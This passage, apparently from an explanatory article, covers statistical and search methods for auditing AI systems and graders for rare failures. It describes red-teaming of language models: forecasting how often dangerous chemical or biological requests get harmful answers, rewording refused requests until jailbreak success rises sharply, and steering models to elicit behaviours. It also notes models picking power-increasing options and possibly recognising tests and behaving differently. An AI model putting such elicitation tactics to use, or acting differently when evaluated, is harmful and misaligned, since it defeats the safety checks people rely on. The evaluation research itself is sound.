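The same line can also be used to estimate how many queries produce the behaviour routinely, for instance more than half the time. In the example, the line reaches 50 per cent at about one query in 140 million. Another use is to estimate the probability that at least one answer in a whole deployment shows the behaviour, when each query gets one answer. This probability can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce the behaviour. With 100,000 queries that each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of failure, it is 63 per cent.

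### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base versions, using requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological subjects. A language model without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries on each subject. In most experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate it from the tested model's word probabilities without sampling any answers. They made forecasts from evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with the worst query in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

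For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is the same as assuming that −log p is log-normal. The average query strongly influences the log-normal forecast but has no effect on the line through the top ten.

| Forecast of the worst query | Line through top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

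An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous, because they make a developer think the model is safer than it is. The line does better on both measures, but a factor of 50 is still a large average error. Jones and colleagues also report that 72 per cent of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. The method therefore seems roughly right most of the time but very wrong in a substantial minority of cases.

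The average error fell from 2.0 to 1.3 powers of ten as the evaluation set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, while the log-normal fit hardly improved. The improvement makes sense because the ten highest scores in a set of 100 are the top tenth of the queries, which is not an extreme tail.

The probability of one exact sentence is a poor substitute for the probability of any harmful answer, so the researchers ran a smaller test. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a keyword that indicated a harmful answer. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten. They also forecast how often a model with different standing instructions would choose an undesirable option in multiple-choice questions, such as one that increased its own power. For the worst case, the average error was 0.05 in the probability itself, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. These probabilities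 were much larger than those of the exact sentences, which leaves less room for errors of many powers of ten.

None of these tests covered a deployment more than about a thousand times larger than the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries but could not check this because they would have had to generate the queries.

### Making rare failures cheaper to measure

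A forecast of this kind needs good estimates of small probabilities, and plain sampling requires many samples to produce them. Several papers from 2026 reduce that number with importance sampling, in which the auditor draws extra cases that are likely to fail and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

Suppose one essay in 1,000 is a poem, and an auditor suspects that the grader fails on poems. The auditor collects 500 poems and 500 ordinary essays. Poems are now 500 times as common as in normal use, so each one counts as 1/500 of a case, while each ordinary essay counts as about two. If the grader fails on 400 poems and no ordinary essays, the estimated failure rate is 400/500 divided by 1,000, or 0.08 per cent. A random audit of the same size would have contained about one poem. However, the auditor needs a good guess about where the failures lie, because a single failure on an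 ordinary essay would add 0.2 percentage points and more than triple the estimate.

Angell and colleagues apply the idea to harmful answers. They change the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample answers from the altered model, and weight each one by how much more or less probable it is under the original model. With 1,000 altered samples per query, their estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 can be enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. They left out queries for which the ordinary samples contained no failure, so the comparison did not test the method on the rarest failures. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which outside auditors often lack, and any mistakes by the program that judges the answers carry over into the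 estimates.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a technique from statistical physics that needs only the model's outputs. They studied a small model that writes children's stories and asked how often it produces text that is very hard to read, as scored by a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Their program repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result by a rule that favours high scores. The researchers ran this with several strengths of preference and combined the results mathematically to recover the original probabilities. With about as much computation as it takes to generate 4.2 million ordinary stories, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could detect. The paper's lay summary mentions properties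 that occur in an estimated one in a hundred trillion stories. The researchers found that longer runs might change the most extreme estimates substantially, though probably not their order of magnitude.

The stories with extreme scores were often not difficult prose. One repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times without a space. The formula treats this as a very long word and assigns the text a high reading age, although no age group could make sense of it. The rare cases were therefore failures of the readability formula as much as of the model.

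To study failures in simple arithmetic, Kim and colleagues replaced the names and numbers in school exercises with variables and produced about 100,000 versions of each exercise. The failures were very unevenly spread. In three examples, each from a different model, a single value of one variable appeared in 81 to 86 per cent of the failures. One model repeatedly went wrong when it had to find two sevenths of a number of golf balls.

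Their method starts with all values equally likely, samples some problems, and shifts the sampling towards values that appear in the failures. After ten rounds, it estimates the overall failure rate with the same kind of weights as in the poem example. In the best case, one model on one exercise, this needed 156 times fewer samples than uniform sampling. No other combination of model and exercise reached a factor of 20. Most gains were above 2, but a few combinations gained almost nothing. The researchers note that the method helps less when failures are spread widely. It also benefits from arithmetic problems having known answers, which provide reference scores without extra work.

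Other methods change the model or divide the problem into stages. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a less safe version of itself, measure how often various blends fail, and extrapolate to the original. The factor of 30 refers to how well the method separates queries that fail at least once in 100,000 attempts from those that never do, not to the accuracy of the estimated rates. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues sample only from the original model but focus on partial answers that seem likely to end in failure. In *SCARCE* (2026), Wang, Dong and colleagues split a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event might be split into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of following the last.

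### When the deployed cases come from somewhere else

All these methods estimate failure rates for a particular distribution of cases, so the estimates apply to deployment only if the deployed cases come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and satisfy it in their experiments by drawing the test and deployment queries from the same source. Angell and colleagues also successfully forecast the risk of unseen queries, but they obtained those queries by randomly splitting one collection of reworded requests, which can put two versions of the same request on opposite sides of the split.

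The assumption may be reasonable when users do not react to the program. But the overall failure rate depends on both the failure rate for each kind of case and each kind's share of all cases. Selection breaks the assumption because a selector can change those shares while the program stays the same.

Suppose the essay grader fails on every essay that follows a certain template and on no others, and one essay in 100,000 follows it. A random audit of 3,000 essays will probably find nothing, and the auditor will correctly report an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. A tutor then discovers the template and teaches it to 1 per cent of pupils. The rate rises to about 1 per cent, ten times the auditor's limit and a thousand times the old rate.

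The concentrated failures that Kim and colleagues found would help a selector as much as they help an auditor. If one value appears in 5 per cent of problems and accounts for 82 per cent of the failures, someone who always uses that value will see about 16 times the average failure rate.

Forecasts of the worst query cover a selector's search for a bad query, but not the repeated use of that query afterwards. In the straight-line example, a person who tries 100,000 random queries and keeps the worst should end up with one that causes a failure about 16 per cent of the time. If that person publishes the query and others use it a million times, it will produce about 160,000 failures, which a forecast for a million fresh random queries would not include.

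People can also improve a query instead of drawing a new one. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent in the most harmful version. The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be too high (the optimizer's curse), but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. A user who rephrases a refused request until something works is therefore selecting among wordings, and the average over the original wordings is a poor guide to what that user will get.

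An auditor who knew the new share of each kind of case could correct an old sample by giving more weight to the kinds that had become common, much as importance sampling does. But reweighting cannot account for a kind of case that is missing from the sample, and a sample of 3,000 would almost certainly not include the tutor's template.

The auditor can instead draw a new random sample from the cases that the program receives now. Once 1 per cent of essays follow the template, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the scores decide university admissions, it makes sense to draw some of the sample from the essays with the highest marks, because over-rated essays are likely to be among them. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. Repeated sampling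 can detect the template even if nobody has guessed that it exists, but only after pupils have started to use it.

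## Audits that search for the worst cases

An auditor who wants to find such a template before pupils start using it has to search for it. Search audits differ mainly in steering, which is how much earlier results determine the next case the auditor tries. An audit with no steering checks a large set of existing cases, while in a heavily steered one a language model invents cases, receives the results and invents better ones. Four of the five designs below come from papers published between 2017 and 2023, so their figures describe models that developers have since replaced.

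### Keeping the failures from a fixed pool

The simplest design is to run the program on a large pool of cases and keep those it gets wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used this design in *Natural Adversarial Examples* to build a test set called ImageNet-A. They started from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to train and test image classifiers, and chose 200 of its 1,000 classes so that confusing any two would be a glaring mistake, such as calling a Persian cat a candle. Then they downloaded photographs of objects in these classes from websites such as Flickr, where users had already labelled them.

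Two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, labelled ten crops of each photograph. The researchers discarded the photograph if either version got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15 per cent confidence. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, at most 15 times on the shortlist. They then searched the shortlist by hand for clear pictures that showed only one class. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the filter, 1,452 reached the shortlist and 80 entered the test set. With more time, the researchers could have chosen hundreds more.

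This design requires only the classifier's outputs, but the manual work took graduate students several months. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2 per cent of the 7,500 photographs right, while the students got about 90 per cent right. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90 per cent on standard ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The ResNet-50's low score is unsurprising, since the researchers had removed every photograph that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. The low scores of classifiers that were not used in the selection are more informative. DenseNet-121 scored about 2 per cent, and a larger classifier of a quite different type scored 28 per cent.

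A school authority could do the same with an archive of essays that teachers have already marked, with little work beyond running the grader. The archive would have to be large, though. Hendrycks and colleagues note that if they had used only ImageNet's own test set, some classes would have had no photographs left after the first filter. The archive also would not contain templates that pupils have never used.

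### Keeping the worst of several random variations

An auditor can also make new cases by altering old ones. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width or height. In their "worst-of-10" test, they tried ten random combinations of rotation and shift on each image and kept the one on which the classifier did worst. They compared this with a single random combination and with a full grid of 775 combinations. The table gives the share of images that a standard classifier still labelled correctly, for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten classes.

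| Test | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 76% | 93% |
| One random change | 63% | 61% |
| Worst of 10 random changes | 48% | 20% |
| Worst of the full grid | 31% | 3% |
| Step-by-step search using the model's internals | 63% | 63% |

Only the last of these tests needs access to the model's internals. It calculates which small change in angle or position would increase the model's error most, makes that change, and repeats this up to 200 times. Despite this access, it did much worse than ten random tries, because the error has many small peaks where such a search gets stuck.

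The failures were also unevenly spread across pictures. Of the ImageNet pictures, 48 per cent survived ten tries, but only about 1 per cent would have survived (0.63 to the power of 10) if every picture had the same 37 per cent chance of failing on each try. Some pictures must therefore fail easily while others withstand almost any change.

Nobody has to look at the new images in this design, because a tilted picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog, and the original label can serve as the reference score for every variation. Later classifiers still had the problem. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that moving an image by a single pixel significantly changed the model's internal description of it for about 40 per cent of test images, even with the leading models of the time. They also proposed a way of choosing crops that reduced successful one-pixel attacks to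 less than 5 per cent but lowered accuracy by 1 per cent.

### A small search worked by hand

The two designs combine naturally if the auditor varies only the worst cases from a pool. Suppose the essay grader's unrounded marks have normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and a failure is an error of more than one point. Slightly fewer than one essay in 1,000 is then a failure. Suppose also that a panel of teachers judges every essay perfectly. (Real teachers sometimes misjudge an essay, and the search would keep some of those cases too.)

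In the first round, the auditor takes 1,000 essays, subtracts the teachers' mark from the grader's and keeps the ten largest overestimates. In the second round, the auditor writes 100 variations on each of the ten and again keeps the ten largest overestimates among the 1,000 new essays. The third round repeats the second. If each variation changes the error by a random, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the results will typically look like this:

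| Round | Smallest overestimate kept | Largest overestimate kept | Share of ordinary essays with an overestimate as large as the smallest kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | about 1 in 130,000 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1 in several billion |

The most overscored essay in the first round might be a weak piece about school uniforms that is worth 2.0 but gets 3.0 because it repeats the wording of the question in every paragraph. A variation with longer words gets 3.5. Adding a quotation to each paragraph of that variation raises the score to 4.1, although the teachers still think it is worth 2.0. The whole search uses 3,000 essays and finds an overestimate of 2.1, while the largest overestimate among 3,000 unrelated essays would be only about 1.1.

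The tutor described earlier, who tried out essays in a similar way, saw only the marks and so kept real improvements along with errors. An auditor with reference scores can select for the error alone, but teachers have to read all 3,000 essays to provide those scores. The auditor can avoid most of this work by making only changes that cannot improve an essay, such as repeating the conclusion, because any rise in the mark is then an error.

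The search also loses variety quickly. About half of the ten essays kept in the second round will be variations on the worst essay from the first. If the original ten had ten different faults, the auditor may learn about only two or three of them in detail.

### Learning where failures are likely

When each test takes a lot of time or computation, it helps to predict which cases will fail before running them. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did this for two control programs in a simulator. One drove a car and failed if it hit a wall, and the other kept a human figure standing and failed if the figure fell.

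A predictor has to learn from examples of failure, and a good program produces very few. The simulated figure typically fell once in 110,000 attempts, after its controller had trained on only about 300,000. The researchers therefore used records from the training period, when earlier versions of the controller failed much more often. Each record contained the starting situation, the stage of training and whether the attempt had failed. A neural network learned from these records to estimate the probability of failure in a new situation. To test the finished controller, the researchers drew a batch of random starting situations, simulated only the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this until they found a failure.

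| Median over five controllers | Car | Human figure |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Attempts needed, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in attempts | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time needed, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time needed, including training the predictor | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

The time needed fell by a factor of 27 for the car and 61 for the figure. These factors are much smaller than 198 and 3,100 because most of the remaining time went on training the predictor. The larger factors would matter more if each attempt involved a real car and a test driver.

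The method needs the training records, which a developer has but an outside auditor usually doesn't. It assumes that earlier versions fail in ways related to how the finished one fails, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method would be insufficient otherwise. They also tried repeating the situations in which the controller had failed during training. This often helped, but for one of the five human figures it found no failures, because the controller had learned to handle exactly those situations without becoming safe in general.

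For the essay grader, the training records could be past cases in which teachers disagreed with earlier versions of the program. Teachers would then read only the new essays with the highest predicted error.

### People and a program searching together

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdaVision, a tool for finding groups of related images that a model gets wrong. The user types a description, such as "stop sign", and the tool fetches matching pictures from a collection of five billion. The user marks some of the model's answers as right or wrong and rejects pictures that are off the subject or unrealistic. The tool then fetches more pictures that resemble both the description and the failures found so far. When the user has seen enough of one group, the language model GPT-3 suggests others, based on the descriptions that have produced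 the most failures.

The researchers asked 40 people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field to test strong models for 15 to 20 minutes at a time. Participants found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with a version that ignored earlier results. Twelve people found at least two distinct groups of failures using AdaVision, compared with one person using the other version. One classifier, for example, tended to predict "microwave" when an image showed a kitchen worktop, and a commercial program missed stop signs partly covered in snow.

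A group is useful only if a classifier also fails on new pictures that fit the group's description. So the researchers fetched 50 new pictures for each of 30 groups, and did the same with groups from Domino, a program that clusters a model's known errors and writes a caption for each cluster. They tested two classifiers. The AdaVision searches had targeted only the stronger one.

| Source of the groups | Failure rate, stronger classifier | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
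|---|---|---|
| Plain description, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1% | 16% |
| Domino, two versions | 7% and 9% | 20% and 25% |
| AdaVision | 28% | 57% |

Gao and colleagues summarise AdaVision's advantage over automatic clustering as a factor of two to three. The comparison favoured Domino in one respect, because it excluded at least a third of Domino's captions, which either made no sense (such as "a photo of skiing at sandal") or did not mention the right object. But one of the researchers ran the AdaVision sessions for two of the six classes, and may have been better at it than an ordinary user.

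The tool needs only the model's outputs, but using it takes some of a trained person's time. It also depends on the image collection, which covers everyday scenes well but may be unsuitable for medical or satellite images. The text search gets worse as descriptions become more complicated.

### Language models that run the search

More recently, researchers have used language models to do most of the searching. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looks for questions that another language model answers wrongly. It starts with questions from an existing test and arranges new ones in a tree, with each branching off from the question it was based on. A broad search produces questions on topics unlike those already covered, while a local search makes small changes to a promising question. The language model writing the questions can search the web and run code to work out the right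 answers.

To decide which question to build on next, the program calculates a priority for each candidate:

priority = p + β × √(log N / n)

Here n is the number of follow-up questions the program has tried from this candidate, p is the share of those that the target model got wrong, N is the number tried from the question one level up, and β is a constant. Suppose N is 12 and β is 1. A candidate with six failures in ten tries has a priority of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. A candidate with one failure in two tries has a priority of 0.5 + 1.1 = 1.6. The program chooses the second candidate despite its lower failure rate, because two tries are too few to judge it by. A larger β gives more weight to questions that have had few tries.

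Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, at an average cost of less than 10 US cents per test case. They sorted the failures into clusters by both kind of mistake and topic. For the four models in this comparison, their search produced 10 to 19 clusters, while existing tests produced 2 to 6. For Llama-3.1-8B, an older and fairly small model, both sources gave about 240 clustered failures, but those from the search formed 19 clusters and those from existing tests formed 4, so the difference isn't simply due to the search finding more failures. The search also made that model fail on 71 to 90 per cent of the questions, depending on the starting test, compared with 35 to 67 per cent for two earlier automatic methods.

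Many undesirable behaviours may take a whole conversation to appear, unlike a wrong answer to a question. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a tool Anthropic released in December 2025, starts from a researcher's description of a behaviour. One language model interprets the description, proposes varied scenarios, and plays the user in conversations with the model under test. Another, the judge, scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The researchers produced results for four behaviours and 16 models within a few days.

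To test Bloom, the researchers gave ordinary models secret instructions that produced ten quirks. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten altered models from their unaltered versions. The tenth quirk was self-promotion, which the unaltered model showed about as often. The researchers also scored 40 conversations by hand. The best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, although they had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes.

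Bloom adapts within a conversation but does not use the results of one conversation to improve the next. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, August 2026) adds this feedback and also steers the target's replies towards the behaviour being tested, while keeping them plausible for the unaltered model. The steering does not require access to the target's internal parameters, but it does require the probabilities that the target assigns to its next words, which many commercial services do not reveal. With about the same computing time, the extended version elicited more of the behaviour than plain Bloom in 30 of 32 combinations of four models and eight behaviours. The behaviours ranged from political bias to a harmless control, bringing up goblins for no reason. All four models were small, so the advantage may differ in size for leading models.

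### Coverage, realism and the searcher's ideas

| Design | Failures it tends to miss | Realism of the inputs | Main source of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool | Any that are not in the pool | Real cases, unaltered | Whoever collected the pool |
| Random variations | Any outside the chosen kinds of change | Depends on the limits set on the changes | The auditor's choice of changes |
| Learned predictor | Any unlike the failures of earlier versions | As good as the simulator or pool | Past failures |
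| People with a program | Groups that nobody thinks of describing | Real images, screened by people | The users and a language model |
| Language model | Scenarios that the model does not propose | Invented questions and conversations | The language model |

A search can produce many failures and still have poor coverage, as in the worked example. Several of the designs include a precaution against this. ImageNet-A limited repeated confusions, AdaVision's users had instructions to change the subject after eight to ten failures, and ProbeLLM includes a broad search. These precautions use tries that could have gone toward finding a more severe worst case.

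Good coverage of the kinds of failure also takes more attempts than finding a single failure. When Uesato and colleagues used their predictor to estimate how often the human figure falls, they needed a sample that represented all the ways of falling. The predictor then reduced the number of attempts by a factor of 34, compared with 3,100 for finding a single fall. The reduction was still large, which suggests that the predictor had not overlooked any common kind of fall.

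None of the designs can show that it has found every kind of failure, but comparing two searches gives some indication of how much remains unfound. If two independent searchers keep finding the same groups of failures, there are probably few common groups left to find. Huang and colleagues clustered equal numbers of failures from their search and from existing tests, and only a small fraction of the clusters contained both. They reasonably take this as evidence that their method finds new kinds of failure. It also suggests there may be many kinds that neither source contains.

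Unaltered photographs and essays are the most realistic inputs, because people have already produced them. Variations are realistic only if the auditor limits the changes to plausible ones. A camera may well be tilted by 10 degrees, but a pupil is unlikely to submit an essay with every second word replaced. It is harder to judge how realistic conversations invented by a language model are. Skapars and Manino acknowledge that the scenarios can be artificial, and that a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently.

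When a language model runs the search, its habits also affect what the audit finds. Gupta and colleagues had several models propose political questions for the same test. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4 produced more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. In another experiment, four models took turns playing the user in the same scenarios. For one quirk, the altered and unaltered models differed by about one point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 played the user, and by about six points when the others did. An auditor who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded the quirk was absent.

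For this reason, it makes sense to search with more than one language model and also to check a fixed pool, which doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what a failure looks like. Checking a large enough archive would expose an essay grader that fails on poems, even if neither the auditor nor the language model had thought of poems.

### Would anyone meet these cases?

One objection to search audits is that they prove very little, because anyone who looks hard enough will find something wrong with any program. On this view, if a program misscores an essay only after thousands of deliberate alterations, no pupil will write that essay, and the money spent on finding it would have been better spent on ordinary mistakes.

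Selectors also make many tries. If 50,000 pupils each submit ten practice essays, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 essays will turn up about five times. Some failures appear after far fewer tries, as the worst-of-10 test shows. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that such errors are a concern even when nobody is attacking the system.

Only one ordinary essay in several billion is overrated by as much as the essays from the third round of the worked example, and no school system marks enough essays to expect one by chance. But a tutor who sees the marks and builds on the highest-scoring essays could also produce essays this overrated, though probably in more rounds than the auditor. How much the auditor's finding matters therefore depends on whether the people who use the grader get feedback from it. Pupils who each submit one essay a year and never see the score can hardly search for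 overrated essays at all.

The objection is strongest when the audit does something that no selector can do. Users of a chatbot cannot steer its choice of words from within, as BLOOM-WILT does. Skapars and Manino tested whether this matters by sampling ordinary, unsteered replies to the same messages and keeping the highest-scoring one. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, matching the score of one steered reply took between 11 and 898 ordinary replies, with a median of about 49. A service with millions of users easily produces that many. However, the ordinary replies were not the same as the steered ones, and users would have to send messages like those the auditor wrote.

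An auditor can answer much of the objection in advance by giving the search the same limits as the likely selector. For the essay grader, the search would submit only essays a pupil could hand in, use only the marks as feedback, and stop after as many tries as a tutoring firm could afford. The teachers would then read the highest-scoring essays.

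## What a failure found by search proves

Suppose the teachers agree that the essay on school uniforms is worth 2.0, but the grader gave it 4.1. The auditor may want to claim that the grader can fail, that it fails often, or that the grader, not the teachers, made the mistake. Each claim needs different evidence. One case with a correct reference score is enough to show that the grader can fail. If the grader's maker had promised that the grader never overrates an essay by more than a point, this essay would disprove that, no matter how many others the auditor tried first.

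### From one failure to a frequency

Like any failure found by search, the essay does not show how common such failures are. To estimate that, the auditor first has to describe a group of essays that includes this one, so that someone can draw new essays from it. Huang and colleagues distinguish a failure case, a single question that a model gets wrong, from a failure mode, a recurring pattern with a common cause. To find where a pattern ends, their program compares failures at the edge of a cluster with the most similar questions that the model answered correctly. An auditor who did this by hand might find that the grader overrates essays that repeat the question in every paragraph, but not essays that repeat it once.

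The auditor cannot estimate a group's failure rate from the essays that suggested the group, because those essays were chosen for having failed. New essays drawn at random from the group don't have this problem, but they can still mislead an auditor who examines many groups. A test at the 5 per cent level gives a false alarm at most one time in 20 when nothing is wrong. If an auditor applies such a test to 20 independent, sound groups, the probability of at least one false alarm can be as high as 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Testing each group at the 0.25 per cent level lowers this to about 5 per cent, but the auditor has to know in advance that there will be 20 tests.

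An auditor who chooses each group after seeing the last result, and stops when the evidence looks strong, doesn't know in advance how many tests there will be. Repeatedly testing one growing sample also raises the risk of a false alarm. The risk grows more slowly than it would with independent tests, but it keeps growing. With an ordinary test, an auditor who checks after every new case and never stops will certainly get a false alarm eventually.

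### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that lets the auditor choose the cases and stop at any time. The test is meant for developers who check a program on only 10 to 50 cases, picking each one based on the last result. The auditor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets on each case that the program will fail. If the program is as good as it should be, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large gain is evidence against the program.

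Suppose a school authority tolerates failures on 10 per cent of the essays in any sizeable group. The auditor names a group, and somebody draws an essay from it at random. With a stake of 3, a failure multiplies the auditor's wealth by 1 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.7, and a pass multiplies it by 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7. If exactly 10 per cent of the group fail, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1, so the bet is fair. If fewer fail, the auditor loses money on average. Three failures in five essays would give these results:

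| Essay | Result | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 3.7 |
| 2 | Pass | 2.6 |
| 3 | Failure | 9.6 |
| 4 | Pass | 6.7 |
| 5 | Failure | 24.8 |

The auditor can report a failing group once the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm. For 5 per cent, the threshold is 20. If an auditor who stops at 20 had a 6 per cent chance of getting there, the average final wealth would be at least 0.06 × 20 = 1.2. That is impossible when every bet is fair or worse, because the average can't exceed the starting wealth of 1. The argument works for any way of choosing the groups, the stakes and the stopping time, as long as the auditor makes each choice before seeing the result it concerns. Discarding losing bets, or picking the worst essay in a group instead of drawing one at random, would break the guarantee.

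This freedom weakens the evidence. If an auditor had decided beforehand to check exactly five essays, and the true failure rate were 10 per cent, three or more failures would occur by chance in only 0.9 per cent of audits. A wealth of 24.8 is weaker evidence, equivalent to about 4 per cent (1 divided by 24.8).

The size of the stake also matters. A stake of 3 works best if 37 per cent of the group fail, and the auditor then typically needs about 12 essays. If 20 per cent fail, which is still twice the tolerated rate, this stake tends to shrink the auditor's wealth. A stake of 1 would make it grow, but the auditor would typically need about 70 essays. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tried adjusting the stake to the failure rate seen so far. In another variation, the auditor divides the initial wealth among bets that start at different times, so that losses during the search for a weak group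 do not use up all of it. The two variations together detected failing groups most often.

### What passing an audit certifies

Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, compare the null hypothesis of a statistical test to a legal presumption. Both stand until the evidence refutes them, and both place the burden of proof on whoever wants to show the opposite. In the betting example, the presumption favours the grader, but an auditor who runs out of time without reaching 20 has not shown that the grader is sound.

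Zhou and colleagues therefore set up two opposed null hypotheses. The "model's null" is that the program has no failure mode, where a failure mode is a group that makes up at least a given share of all cases and has an accuracy below the target. Their experiments used a minimum share of 5 per cent. If the authority used the same share, a wealth of 20 would be evidence that more than 0.5 per cent of all essays fail (10 per cent of 5 per cent). The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of m cases and will choose only failing groups from then on. The program passes the audit if the evidence refutes the auditor's null.

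No valid test can pass the grader with any real power before the search budget runs out, because a strategy that has found nothing after 30 cases might still find a failure by the 40th. From case m, the last in the budget, the auditor therefore keeps a second account, which starts at 1 and grows with each pass. With a target accuracy of 90 per cent and a bet designed for a true accuracy of 95 per cent, a pass multiplies this account by 1.056 and a failure halves it. The account must reach 20 for the grader to pass, which takes 56 passes in a row. With a budget of 40, the grader would need about 95 essays to pass, while three failures in a row at the start would be enough to fail it.

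Both accounts can use the threshold of 20 without correcting for running two tests, because the two hypotheses cannot both be true, although they can both be false. If the grader has a failure mode that the auditor is too unskilled to find, the auditor's null is false and the grader may pass. That verdict is correct, but it is more about the auditor's strategy than the grader. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows without limit, provided that the auditor is sure to eventually settle on failing groups if any exist. Sampling at random and learning from the results with a suitable statistical method satisfies this condition. The theorem describes an ideal case, since real audits have limited budgets.

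Zhou and colleagues suggest that m can match the number of cases a typical user might try. If m matched the number a tutoring firm might try, a pass would suggest that a firm with the auditor's skill and patience would not have settled on a kind of essay on which the scoring system fails too often, though a more skilful firm might have.

The experiments confirm that the auditor's skill matters. The first used 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in chemistry, biology and physics. The researchers simulated an AI system by assigning a probability of a correct answer to each subject and level, so they knew what the audit should find. In the version with the largest fault, accuracy in chemistry was 25 to 40 per cent, against a target of 85 per cent. Auditors could check up to 250 answers, and the researchers repeated each audit 100 times.

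An auditor that knew where the fault lay could prove it with 15 to 25 answers. This figure is optimistic for ordinary use because it excludes the work of finding the fault. Adaptive auditors, which used the wording of questions to learn where a program was likely to fail, did better than auditors that followed a fixed plan. The fixed-plan auditors frequently passed programs that had a failure mode, and Zhou and colleagues warn that people could mistake such a pass for proof that a program is robust. When there was no fault, the adaptive auditors needed more answers than the others to pass the program because they were better at finding the questions it handled worst.

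The second experiment used a real program that extracts facts about housing, drug use, safety and similar matters from hospital notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, and the program agreed with them 88 per cent of the time. The adaptive auditor was not given the agreement rate for any category but soon concentrated on the categories with low rates. Agreement was lowest, at 58 per cent, on whether a patient had high priority. Every disagreement with the annotators counted as the program's error, but high priority is partly a matter of judgement, so the annotators may well have been wrong in some of these cases.

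### When the reference score is wrong

A search for failures looks for cases where the scorer and the reference disagree, so it also finds mistakes in the reference. Suppose both make yes-or-no decisions, each is wrong on 1 per cent of cases, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so each is at fault in half of the disagreements. If the scorer's error rate falls to 0.1 per cent, the reference is at fault in about 91 per cent of the disagreements.

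| In 100,000 cases | Scorer errs on 1% | Scorer errs on 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the scorer is wrong | 990 | 99 |
| Only the reference is wrong | 990 | 999 |
| Both are wrong, so they agree | 10 | 1 |
| Share of disagreements that are the reference's fault | 50% | 91% |

The scorer makes fewer errors in the second column, while the reference is no worse. If an auditor keeps the same panel of teachers as the scorer improves, a growing share of the "failures" will be the panel's own mistakes.

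Graded marks behave similarly. An essay's apparent error is the grader's mark minus the teachers' mark, which equals the grader's error minus the teachers' error. If both errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.3 points for the grader and 0.15 for the teachers, then when an essay seems overrated by 1 point, the grader has on average overrated it by 0.8 and the teachers have underrated it by 0.2. If the teachers' errors varied as much as the grader's, each would account for half of the gap on average.

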